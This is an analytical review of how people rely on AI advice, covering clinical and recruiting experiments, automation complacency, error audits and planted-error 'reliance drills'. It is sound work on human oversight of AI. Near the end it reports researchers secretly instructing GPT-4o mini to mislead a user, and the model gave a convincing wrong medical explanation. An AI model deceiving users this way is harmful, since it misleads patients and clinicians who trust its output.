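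| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Name of the pattern | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
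| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 947 |

The name "beneficial over-reliance" is confusing, because it describes a person replacing a wrong answer with the AI's right one, which most people would call good judgement. Only "detrimental over-reliance" is over-reliance in the usual sense, and the 21 decisions in that category are the induced errors.

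The first and last rows may count people as relying on the AI when their first answer already matched its answer. The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's in 71% of decisions, but their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, had already matched in 67%. In the 507 decisions where their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 67 times, or 13%. An analyst who used the 71% agreement rate as r would overestimate it by a factor of more than five.

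Only disagreements between a person and the AI are informative, so many recent experiments report two rates for these cases. Relative AI reliance is how often people with a wrong first answer switch to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance is how often people with a right first answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Subtracting relative self-reliance from 1 gives the rate of reliance on wrong advice that leads to induced errors.

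*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both with 46 doctors who work in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, the doctor then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctor judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer. The wrong advice consisted of the model's own mistakes rather than planted errors.

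The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where it was right and they had been wrong, and gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 where it was wrong and they had been right. The table compares these rates with those calculated from Campagner and colleagues' counts.

| Study | Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | Gave up a right first answer after wrong advice | Share of all the AI's errors that turned a right answer wrong |
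|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions (CORA) | 64% | 35% | 18% |
| Knee MRI | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 41% | 14% | 5% |
| Spinal X-rays | 81% | 10% | 8% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 37% | 15% | 9% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 34% | 15% | 7% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 34% | 22% | 16% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 36% | 19% |

In all eight studies, people adopted right advice more often than wrong advice, so using one value of r for both would overstate the harm. The figures in the last column are even lower because many of the AI's errors fell on cases that the person had already got wrong. Multiplying those figures by the AI's failure rate gives the rate of induced errors. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, and 18% of those is 2.3% of all decisions. Using the doctors' overall rate of siding with CORA in disagreements, about 58%, would give 7.3%, about three times the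 correct rate.

The first two columns also cast doubt on one of Campagner and colleagues' explanations. They found synergy, in which a clinician with AI is more accurate than either the clinician or the AI alone, in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who overruled it were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, which they call a "dominance trap". But the radiologists in the knee study overruled the AI too often. They kept their own answer in 440 of their 507 disagreements with it, and only 202 of those answers were right. In the other three studies without synergy, clinicians likewise rejected correct advice in more than half of the cases where it would have helped them.

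### How the advice looks and when it arrives

Reliance on wrong advice averaged 35% in Chanda and colleagues' study but varied widely. Doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions (65%) when they thought at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 (8%) when they thought none did. Citations also raised adoption when CORA was right, from 34% to 77%.

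The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged how well the answers were supported. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources generously, in which case the citations didn't cause the switch. Still, the results suggest that a model whose errors come with plausible references could do more harm than one with the same failure rate whose errors look unsupported.

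Timing also affects reliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Experiments that ask participants for their own answer first therefore probably produce lower values of r than workplaces where people see the AI's output first. The reviewer in the office example sees the output first, because they start from a finished draft.

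### Whether expertise protects people

The largest effects come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

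| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a test with a reliable AI would have shown little benefit from experience. Experience helped more when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists then got more than half of their ratings wrong.

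Later studies also found that wrong AI advice does more harm to the accuracy of people with less training. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found that correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points for all participants and 13.0 for students, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 for students. In the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong scores lowered accuracy by 18 points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 for doctors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with 20 trainee radiologists, found that more advanced training had a strong protective effect, though its authors want larger studies to confirm the size of that effect.

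*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contrast, but also the least reliable one. In the study, 21 clinicians used an AI that highlights signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the suggestion was right and never when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right 56% of the time with right suggestions and 67% with wrong ones. These figures give a t of 0.69 for the trainees and −0.10 for the trained clinicians. But the published percentages imply that the trainees' zero comes from four decisions and the trained clinicians' 67% from six, so neither value of t is a useful estimate.

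But expertise doesn't always reduce the harm, because experts start with more correct answers that wrong advice can change. Some of the first evidence came from studies of the kind of mammography tool that Strigini and colleagues modelled. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi and colleagues found that readers using such a tool were more likely than readers without it to miss cancers it had failed to mark. In *How to Discriminate Between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues analysed 50 readers' decisions on 180 mammograms. The tool made no difference on average, but it helped the weaker readers and harmed the stronger ones.

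The copying model can produce this result even if everyone relies on the tool equally. The change in a reader's error rate is r(f − h). Suppose the tool misses 15% of cancers (f = 0.15) and r is 0.4. A weaker reader who misses 20% alone (h = 0.20) will miss two fewer per 100 with the tool, and a stronger reader who misses 5% alone (h = 0.05) will miss four more. In a group with two weak readers for every strong one, the average effect is zero. Experts come out ahead only if they rely on the tool less, or choose better when to rely on it, by enough to offset this disadvantage.

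### The results on one scale

Before these recent trials, the best-known estimate for clinicians came from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). They randomised 457 clinicians in 13 states to see an AI's predictions with or without explanations. A standard model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. If the standard model counts as right advice and the biased one as wrong advice, t is 0.029 + 0.113, or about 0.14.

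The next table compares this with other experiments that allow the calculation. Where the experimenters recorded people's first answers, before they saw any advice, the last column shows the same difference in error rates for those answers. The AI cannot have caused that part of t, which reflects cases that are hard for both people and the AI.

| Experiment | Participants | t | Difference before advice |
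|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 7 orthopaedic specialists | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Respiratory failure cases (2023) | 457 clinicians | 0.14 | not applicable |
| Knee MRI | 12 radiologists | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| ChatGPT with planted errors | 44 doctors | 0.29 | not recorded |
| Mammograms, very experienced | part of a group of 27 | 0.37 | not recorded |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 21 endoscopists | 0.53 | 0.34 |
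| Dermatology questions (CORA) | 46 doctors | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Mammograms, inexperienced | part of a group of 27 | 0.60 | not recorded |

In the office example, where the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 reports, the AI would cause 7 errors if t were 0.14 and 30 if t were 0.60. An analyst who took r from the wrong experiment could easily get an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four. Some of the spread comes from the difficulty of the cases, as the last column shows, but much of it has other causes. The experienced and inexperienced radiologists rated the same mammograms with the same suggestions, and t still differed by 0.23.

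Choosing an experiment from the same profession doesn't help much either. All of these participants worked in medicine, and the values for radiologists alone range from 0.14 to 0.60. The knee and mammogram studies differ in the number of possible answers, the credibility of the AI and whether the radiologists committed to an answer first, and any of these differences could explain the gap. A borrowed value is most defensible if it comes from people with similar experience who see similar advice at the same point in their work. Without such a match, it is more honest to give a range of perhaps 0.1 to 0.6 than a single number.

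Laypeople do not necessarily follow wrong AI advice more often than clinicians do. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which 169 people classified images of tissue samples, half of them with help from a biased AI. On ten samples where the AI's bias made it wrong, people with its help made 2.21 errors on average and people without it made 0.69. This rise in the error rate from 7% to 22% implies an r of about 0.16, close to the 0.19 for clinicians in the 2025 respiratory failure study. However, the researchers had excluded people who did badly during practice, which would tend to leave the more careful ones.

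### The limits of planted errors

Experimenters plant errors because natural ones are often too rare to study. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI whose errors were not planted. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 observations made with it, and in 12 of those, adopting the wrong prediction did harm. That is 10% of the AI's errors, within the range of the earlier studies that recorded first answers. But with only 12 such events, the true share could be from about 5% to 17%, even if all the observations were independent.

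The AI failed in 2.3% of observations in that trial, whereas the suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and the recommendations were wrong for half of the flawed ChatGPT group's cases. This difference matters if people adjust to how often an AI fails. Experiments that vary the AI's reliability can test whether they do. Deliberate errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. A researcher who wants a clinically significant error may invent one that is easier or harder to notice than the mistakes a model makes on difficult cases.

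Short experiments can't show how reliance develops. Participants in the 2025 respiratory failure study spent about 20 minutes on nine cases, which is hardly enough to learn where a model tends to fail. Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 9 points among those who had used a clinical decision tool before and by 12 points among the others. Familiarity may help a little, but the experienced group was also older and included more doctors. Months of use could just as well make people less careful.

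The stakes for participants in that study were also low, since each clinician received a $50 gift card and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. In a hospital, doctors might check the AI's advice more thoroughly for fear of hurting someone, or less thoroughly because other patients are waiting. Jabbour and colleagues accept that clinical pressure could change reliance, and call for studies in real settings.

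Most experiments are further from practice than this one. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI, and about half of the papers acknowledged that the participants or tasks poorly matched real use. Hardly any of this work helps to estimate severity, s. An accuracy score counts every wrong answer equally, so it can't show whether people catch the errors that would do the most damage.

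## Experiments that vary how reliable the AI is

Suppose an office replaces an AI that gets 10% of its drafts wrong with one that gets 5% wrong. Reviewers adopted 30% of the old AI's drafts unchecked. They soon notice that the new AI is better and adopt 60% of its drafts unchecked. Reliance times failure rate is therefore 3% both before the change (0.3 × 0.10) and after it (0.6 × 0.05). An analyst who assumed reliance stayed at 30% would have wrongly predicted a fall to 1.5%.

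A better AI lowers the product only if:

new r ÷ old r < old f ÷ new f

Halving the failure rate therefore reduces harm as long as reliance less than doubles. If the AI and the reviewer fail independently, the rate of induced errors is r × f × (1 − h), so the same condition applies.

Reliance can't exceed 100%, so people who already rely heavily on an AI can't cancel out a large improvement in its reliability by relying on it more. Reviewers who adopt 60% of drafts could at most adopt all of them. If the failure rate halved at the same time, reliance times failure rate would still fall by a sixth.

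The office may also make fewer errors overall when reliance times failure rate stays the same. If reviewers get 10% of reports wrong when working alone, the total in the copying model falls from 100 wrong reports per 1,000 to 70, because reviewers judge fewer reports alone.

When reliance rises gradually with accuracy, the rise seldom cancels the benefit of the improvement. If each extra percentage point of accuracy adds b points of reliance, a small improvement lowers the product of reliance (r) and failure rate (f) whenever r is greater than b × f. With a failure rate of 10% and b = 1, r only has to be above 10%. In the office, five points of accuracy added 30 points of reliance, so b was 6.

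### When checking stops being worth it

A jump that large can be rational. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use alarms and other warning systems, describes a rule that Jessie Yang proposed for people who can find out the truth by checking. If C is the cost of a check and L is the loss from acting on a wrong output, checking is worthwhile only if f × L is greater than C, so a person should stop checking once f falls below C ÷ L.

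If a check costs $5 and a wrong report costs $100, the threshold for checking is a 5% failure rate. When the AI fails 6% of the time, the reviewer checks every report and, if the checks are perfect, lets no errors through. If the failure rate falls to 4%, the reviewer stops checking and lets through 40 errors per 1,000 reports. Multiplying the new failure rate by the old reliance of zero would give a prediction of no errors.

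The office is still better off, because it used to spend $5 per report on checks and now loses $4 per report to errors. But a reviewer who expects to bear only $20 of the $100 loss from an error will stop checking once f falls below 25%. If the AI fails 20% of the time, the office then loses $20 per report on average to save $5 on checking.

In one of Schuler's experiments, 125 students looked for threats in drone images while keeping a moving target centred on another screen. An automated aid signalled whether it had found a threat, and its alarms were right between 18% and 67% of the time, depending on the group. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, and their behaviour moved towards the rule with practice. Schuler wants more evidence before treating the rule as established.

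Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models recruiters in a similar way. A recruiter can either accept an AI's assessment of a candidate or put in the effort to make a perfect judgement. The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because they always do the work themselves, or with a perfect AI, because they always accept its correct assessment. Mistakes happen only between these extremes, so improving a very poor AI at first increases them. The assumption that effort always produces the right answer exaggerates this effect. Dell'Acqua expects a more realistic version to still show the dip in accuracy, though a useless AI would no longer lead to perfect decisions.

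### Experiments with constant and varying reliability

Aviation researchers use the word complacency for a pilot's failure to watch a system that seems to be working. In the classic demonstration, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested 40 people in two experiments (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report on 24 people, had already described the method.

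The participants used a joystick to track a target and managed an aircraft's fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block had 16 gauge faults. The computer corrected those it detected, and the participant had to find the rest. The computer always caught 14 of the 16 faults for some participants (f = 12.5%) and nine for others (f = 44%). For a third group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable.

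After the fourth block, participants whose computer alternated in reliability caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose computer had constant reliability caught far fewer, and according to the 1993 paper, the gap became substantial about 20 minutes into the task. But within the constant-reliability group, it made no significant difference whether the computer missed two faults per block or seven.

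That last result supports the assumption of fixed reliance. If people miss the same share of the computer's failures at both levels, cutting those failures from seven to two proportionally reduces the number of faults that nobody catches. The support is weak, though, because the 24 people were split across four versions of the task, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

Predictability had a much clearer effect. The alternating computer failed 28% of the time on average, between the two constant rates, yet people supervised it better than either constant-rate computer. A value of r measured with an AI whose quality fluctuates would therefore understate the harm from a steady AI with the same average failure rate.

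For the last 20 minutes, the computer detected no faults. People who had experienced constant reliability then improved, but not to the level of the others. The design of the display may help explain why they were slow to adapt. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds even if nobody responded, so somebody who overlooked the fault might never have found out.

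In the 1993 paper, complacency disappeared when participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete for the operator's attention. An experiment in which reviewers have one task and plenty of time will probably underestimate r for a busy office.

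### How much reliance rises with accuracy

The level of reliability matters across many experiments. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people worked on two tasks at once with help from an imperfect warning system. The table shows the average change in their behaviour for every ten-point increase in how often an alarm, or the absence of one, was right.

| Behaviour | Change per ten points of accuracy |
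|---|---|
| Acting on an alarm without checking | +7.4 points |
| Accepting silence without checking | +8.9 points |
| Checking after an alarm | −5.2 points |
| Checking after silence | −9.0 points |

People checked more often than they accepted blindly only when alarms were right less than about 70% of the time, or when the absence of an alarm was right less than about 60% of the time. Most AI systems in use are more accurate than that, so this evidence suggests people would accept most of their output unchecked.

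For alarms and silence together, blind acceptance rose by 5.7 points for every ten points of accuracy, compared with about two points in Tajima's fit. The 5.7-point rise is far too small to cancel the benefit of a better system. When the failure rate f is 20%, improving the system lowers the product of r and f as long as reliance r is above 11%, and r averaged 57% in these studies. If f fell from 20% to 10%, r would rise from 57% to about 63%, and the product would fall from 11.4% to 6.3%. Assuming fixed reliance would give 5.7%, which is about a tenth too low.

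When a system gets worse and people notice, assuming fixed reliance overstates the increase in harm. Schuler cites an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people accepted an alarm system's silence about 25% less often when the accuracy of silence fell from 98% to 93%. Wrong silences became 3.5 times as common, so fixed reliance would predict 3.5 times the harm. If the 25% is a relative fall, harm actually rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level. Acceptance of alarms fell by a similar amount only after a much larger loss of accuracy, from 90% to 70%. People seem to have worried more about missing something than about responding to a false alarm.

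Schuler and Yang's earlier analysis of eight studies, *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, found a similar pattern among people who could not check the underlying information. They connect it with probability matching, the habit of following a system about as often as it is right. This is a poor strategy if all errors are equally bad. When a system is right 90% of the time in a yes-or-no task, someone who rejects a tenth of its recommendations at random will be right 82% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who accepts them all. Probability matching also makes r equal to 1 − f, so the product r × f becomes f × (1 − f), which falls from 9% to 4.75% when f drops from 10% to 5%.

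These slopes are averages over whole experiments, and Schuler treats differences in workload, age and expectations as noise. People reading an AI's written reports may adjust their reliance more or less than people responding to alarms.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the idea of "falling asleep at the wheel" on 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so each candidate had a real test score to compare with the decision. The recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

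They judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with the AI that Dell'Acqua had randomly assigned them, if any, and learned each time whether they had been right. The remaining 32 counted towards the results, without feedback. The instructions told recruiters how accurate their AI was. After Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, the results were:

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Perfect AI |
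|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Decided correctly | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |

Reliance was 1.39 times as high with the better of the two imperfect AIs as with the worse one, but the failure rate was lower by a larger factor, 1.67. The product therefore fell from 13.3% to 11.1%, consistent with the proportionality condition. An analyst who assumed that reliance would stay at 53% would have predicted 8%.

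But these figures for reliance are agreement rates, and the table allows a better calculation. In a yes-or-no task, the share of all decisions in which a recruiter followed a wrong recommendation is:

(share followed + share decided wrongly − AI's accuracy) ÷ 2

This gives 1.4% of decisions with the worse AI and 7.2% with the better one. On these figures, recruiters followed about five times as many wrong recommendations from the better AI, even though it made fewer of them. No fixed value of r could predict this. They followed about 5% of the worse AI's wrong recommendations and 48% of the better AI's. The 5% is hard to believe, because the recruiters were wrong on 28% of candidates when working alone. The inputs are regression estimates, and changing any of them by two or three points would alter the result considerably, so the direction is more credible than the factor of five.

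Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters were less accurate with the better AI, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and not statistically significant (p = 0.52). The difference was larger on a ten-point scale that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but still only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The difference in time is much clearer, although recruiters did not click on significantly more information when they had the worse AI.

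Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but thinks the difference in time is more likely to. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two AIs differently, in addition to giving different percentages. They said the better AI performed "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the worse one performed "well" with "some mistakes". This wording could have affected the recruiters more than the ten-point gap in accuracy.

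Collins's main objection is that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, about 11 points more often than the recruiters who used it. The recruiters made some errors by following its wrong recommendations, but they made more by overriding its correct ones (about 18% of all their decisions, by the calculation above). An employer who gave them a worse AI to keep them alert would lose accuracy that their attention did not restore.

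### Reactions to visible mistakes

People can also overreact to an AI's mistakes. They may abandon a tool after seeing it make even a small error, yet forgive a human adviser for the same error, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In the original office, where f is 5% and h is 10%, suppose one embarrassing draft halves reliance from 40% to 20%. The product falls from 20 errors per 1,000 reports to 10, so an estimate that used the old r would be double the true figure. But total errors rise from 80 to 90, because reviewers do more of the work themselves and are less accurate than the AI.

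In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how 577 people in the United States reacted to an AI's mistakes. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

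Participants who expected the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration, and who cared only about their average winnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have expected to do worse. Even so, bids fell by only six cents, compared with the 20 cents the demonstration would have justified. People undervalued the tool, especially when it was accurate, but they did not overreact to additional errors.

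If reliance is proportional to these bids, it was 29% higher for the tool that failed once in ten attempts than for the one that failed five times in ten. The more reliable tool would then cause about a quarter as much harm as the other, compared with a fifth if reliance were the same for both.

Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. Bids averaged $0.23 after mistakes on easy diagrams and $0.25 after mistakes on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. Mistakes on easy diagrams did lower people's stated expectations of AI more. The experiment measured whether people would use the tool but did not test whether they would catch its mistakes.

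*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how the beliefs behind such choices change as people gain experience with a decision aid and as its errors become more or less noticeable. It distinguishes sensitivity (whether people's estimates of reliability change when reliability does) from calibration (whether those estimates are correct). The bidders in the diagram experiment were somewhat sensitive but poorly calibrated. In the product model, sensitivity determines how much reliance (r) changes when the failure rate (f) does, and poor calibration can leave r too high or too low even if f never changes.

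An overall failure rate can also hide which outputs are unreliable. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants used two versions of an AI, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. Such class imbalance makes an AI suggest the over-represented disease too often.

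Suppose an AI suggests dengue for 300 of 1,000 patients and is wrong about 200 of them, while 20 of its other 700 suggestions are wrong. Its failure rate is 22%. If people learn to follow 10% of the dengue suggestions and 50% of the others, their overall reliance is 38%, and multiplying reliance by failure rate predicts about 84 adopted errors. The true number is 30, because people mostly ignore the suggestions that are likely to be wrong.

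Von Felten and colleagues found that class imbalance disrupted people's ability to rely on the AI when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. With balanced classes, that ability improved over time. The imbalance also reinforced people's tendency to ignore how rare a disease is. An analyst should therefore not assume that users will learn to discount the answer the AI tends to give. If the AI also changes what people think before they see its advice, comparing their first and final answers will miss part of its influence.

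### What determines the direction of the error

Reliance can follow the failure rate only if people find out about failures. They may notice a wrong total, but a missing warning gives them no visible sign of failure. If an AI starts to omit more and nobody notices, reliance (r) doesn't change, and a harm estimate that holds r fixed is about right. The estimate becomes too low if people take the lack of visible errors as proof that the AI is working and check less over time.

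Delayed feedback has a similar effect for a while. Suppose an office handles 1,000 reports a month and its reviewers hear about mistakes only after three months. If f rises from 5% to 15% and r is 40%, the office sends out 60 bad drafts a month, as the product predicts. When the complaints arrive, reviewers halve their reliance to 20%, and the number drops to 30. An estimate that keeps r at 40% is accurate for the first three months and then double the actual number. Immediate feedback, like that in Schuler's drone experiment, would shorten the accurate period to days or hours.

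Small changes in reliability are hard to detect even when every failure is visible. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses when 60 people reported that an aid had become less reliable. The aid started at 75% or 90% reliability, then either stayed the same or dropped by five or ten percentage points without warning. If reliability drops from 90% to 85%, the expected number of failures over 20 decisions rises only from two to three, and there is a 40% chance that the worse aid will fail no more than twice. Over 100 decisions, there is still about a 10% chance that it will fail no more than ten times, the number expected before the drop.

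When failures are very rare, people have almost none to learn from. A reviewer who handles 20 cases a day will see a failure about once every 25 working days if the failure rate is 0.2%, and about once every 50 if it is 0.1%. Reliance is unlikely to differ much between these two rates, so a value measured at one should work for the other. A value from an experiment in which the AI was wrong 30% of the time is probably too low for both. By Schuler's average slope, reliance of 40% at a failure rate of 30% would rise to about 56% at a failure rate of 2%. Multiplying reliance by the 2% failure rate would then give 1.1%, compared with 0.8% if reliance were left at 40%.

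The cost of checking can change r even if f stays the same. If longer drafts raise the cost of a check from $5 to $20, a reviewer who stands to lose $100 from an error will stop checking when the failure rate is below 20%, rather than below 5%. With an AI that fails 10% of the time, the reviewer would go from checking every draft to checking none, and the old value of r would understate the harm. If reviewers lose skill over months of using the AI, this could have the same effect, because each check would be slower and less likely to find an error.

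## Evidence from deployed systems

An office can check the product of reliance and failure rate by predicting an error rate and then auditing finished work. It saves every AI draft before anyone edits it. Auditors take a random sample of cases, work out the right answers without looking at the drafts, and compare those answers with both the draft and the final report. The failure rate, f, is the share of drafts that are wrong. Reliance, r, is roughly the share of those wrong drafts whose mistakes survive into the final report. This share may slightly overstate r because reviewers sometimes make the same mistake on their own.

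Suppose the office took r = 0.40 from a trial and f = 0.05 from the vendor's tests. It would then expect 20 adopted errors per 1,000 reports. An audit of 500 reports should find about ten, but chance alone could produce anywhere from four to 17. An audit of 5,000 should find about 100, with a range of 80 to 120. That range is narrow enough to make the test useful, but auditing so many reports is a lot of work.

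The total could match its prediction exactly by coincidence. If the AI actually fails on 10% of drafts and reviewers adopt only 20% of them, the product is still 2%. The office should compare each factor with its prediction, as well as the total. It should also compare the mix of cases, because a different mix was enough to change the error rate in the mammography example.

### Trial results and ordinary practice

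Nuclear safety researchers compared predictions with how crews performed in staged accidents in simulators. In ordinary work, the closest comparisons come from studies of AI systems that mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. These studies measure how much the AI helps rather than r × f, so they test whether values from trials hold in the clinic but do not test the formula itself.

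Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Based on trials published by 2021, they expected AI to raise the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm from 30% to 35%, for experienced and inexperienced doctors alike. The share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among inexperienced doctors but fell from 28.3% to 26.7% among experienced ones. The drop could be due to chance, but the data rule out a gain as large as the researchers had expected for the experienced doctors.

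The single prediction failed because the two groups responded differently to the same system. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less willing to use the AI effectively, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If so, an average r from the earlier trials would have been wrong for them too.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes drills in which an investigator secretly puts an error into the AI's output and records whether the user catches it. Unlike an audit, a drill doesn't have to wait for the AI to make a mistake. Many companies already test their staff in a similar way by sending them fake scam emails.

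The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients. In about one draft in a thousand, the AI inserts a small but medically important mistake as a drill. If the doctor tries to send the draft, the system blocks the email and explains what happened. Doctors can suspend the drills when a message is urgent. Those who miss errors first get a warning, and repeated failures could lead to a training course. If many people fail, the organisation may need to redesign the work or even remove the AI.

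At that frequency, drills provide little information about any one doctor. A doctor who handles 20 drafts a day would see about five drills a year. But 200 such doctors would see about 1,000 in total, and if they missed 400, the organisation could estimate r for that kind of error at 40%, give or take three percentage points. More frequent drills would produce an estimate sooner but could change the result. If the AI already fails on 5% of drafts, planting an error in another 5% doubles the failure rate that staff experience, and the drills may lead them to check more.

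Missing an AI error doesn't prove that a doctor relied too much on the AI, because some doctors would have made the same mistake without it. An organisation that wants to count the errors caused by AI therefore also needs some answers that doctors gave to similar cases without it.

The choice of error also matters. Investigators can write the errors by hand or have the AI produce them. Hunter and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o mini a hidden instruction to mislead the user, and the model attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition and gave a convincing explanation. Deliberate errors like this, like those planted in experiments, may not resemble natural ones. Reusing real errors that auditors have already found would reduce this problem.

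Drills have other drawbacks. A drill during an emergency could hurt someone, so Hunter and colleagues would leave the timing to a manager who knows when it is safe. For nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Staff may become anxious if they expect to be tricked at any time. Some may switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor, and others may stop using good advice. In the office example, that would raise the total number of errors.

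Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of at least about 150 medical students but do not report running it. One group would answer questions alone, another with AI, and a third with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. Comparing the last two groups' overall scores would show whether the drills had made people too suspicious of the AI.

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, recommends blind tests with planted errors for people who review nuclear safety documents, but gives no trial results. Stein worries that reviewers who check an AI's drafts carefully at first may have stopped two years later, after it has been right almost every time. Repeating the tests could detect this. If reviewers start changing fewer drafts, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have become careless, but carelessness is the more likely explanation if they also catch fewer planted errors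 of the same difficulty.

The best support for drills comes from aviation. According to Stein, training pilots with deliberate automation failures reduces their automation bias more than only warning them that failures are possible, though it doesn't remove the bias. Stein also describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, and then did so in a simulator. Asking staff how they would respond to a wrong output is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

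### Whether people lose skill

A drill measures what people do when the AI is on. Multiplying reliance by failure rate gives zero AI-caused errors when the AI is off, since nobody can rely on it then. A study from Poland suggests that AI may cause errors even when it is off.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

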